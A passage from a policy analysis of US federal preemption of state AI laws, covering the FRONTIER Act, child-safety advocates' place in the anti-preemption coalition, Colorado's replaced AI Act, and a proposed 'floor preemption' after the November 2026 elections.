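The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced on 23 July, offered more to child safety groups. It applies only to developers above the computing threshold used in the state frontier laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), states could no longer place new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Such obligations are the core of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the Act would affect laws already in force. States could still protect minors and regulate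 organisations that use AI, such as employers.

On paper, a parents' group could keep its state laws while its long-term allies lost the power to pass stronger ones. A group that cared only about its own laws would then have little reason to keep fighting, though it might hesitate to stop because many chatbot companies are also frontier developers. A company could argue in court, for example, that the child-safety audits in California's SB 1119 fall under the ban on audit rules rather than the exception for protecting minors. The company would probably lose because of that exception, but perhaps only after years of litigation. Child safety groups therefore have a selfish reason to stay in the coalition, in addition to loyalty to their partners.

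No bargain had become law by early December, so in that sense the coalition held. But it was not fully united. Nine organisations praised the FRONTIER Act when Trahan's office promoted it in July, so some advocates either thought the terms good enough or preferred a national frontier law to further delay. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but would divide the work along similar lines. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. There is a decent argument for this, since a pathogen made with a model in Utah could kill people anywhere. But Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

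People at risk of biased AI decisions fared worse than children. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the best-known state law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and xAI sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state might have weakened an unpopular law even without the lawsuits. Still, the result matches the priorities of the declaration, which has several principles on children and none on discrimination.

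Opposition to preemption comes closer to an incompletely theorized agreement than the declaration does. Its supporters all want states to keep their power to regulate AI, but for different reasons. A parent wants to keep chatbot rules, an AI safety group wants frontier audits, and a state legislator may mostly want to keep the legislature's authority. The letter from the 203 lawmakers is an explicit agreement of this kind. Many other opponents form a looser alliance, because they never agreed on anything and only objected at the same time. The exception for minors in the FRONTIER Act shows how easily such an agreement can break down. Everyone could oppose a freeze on all state AI laws, but people who had never discussed which laws mattered most had no shared position on a freeze that covered only some of them.

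### A federal floor

The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining over the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that turns the bill's preemption clause into "floor preemption", which would override state rules only if they protect people less than the federal law does. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

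A federal floor would largely remove the reason for a separate deal, because neither child protection nor frontier regulation would have to be traded away for the other. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Industry wants federal law to preempt state rules instead. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. He cites state laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. That conflict is a real problem, but CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

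Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that the bill, like most Senate bills, needs to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Either obstacle could revive an offer to trade one group's protections for another's. Even if a federal floor becomes law, courts will have to decide which state rules are more protective. For example, the federal law might give a developer 15 days to report any loss of control over a model, while a state law requires a report within 72 hours but only when someone is hurt. The state rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents, so supporters of the two agendas could reasonably disagree about which rule to keep.
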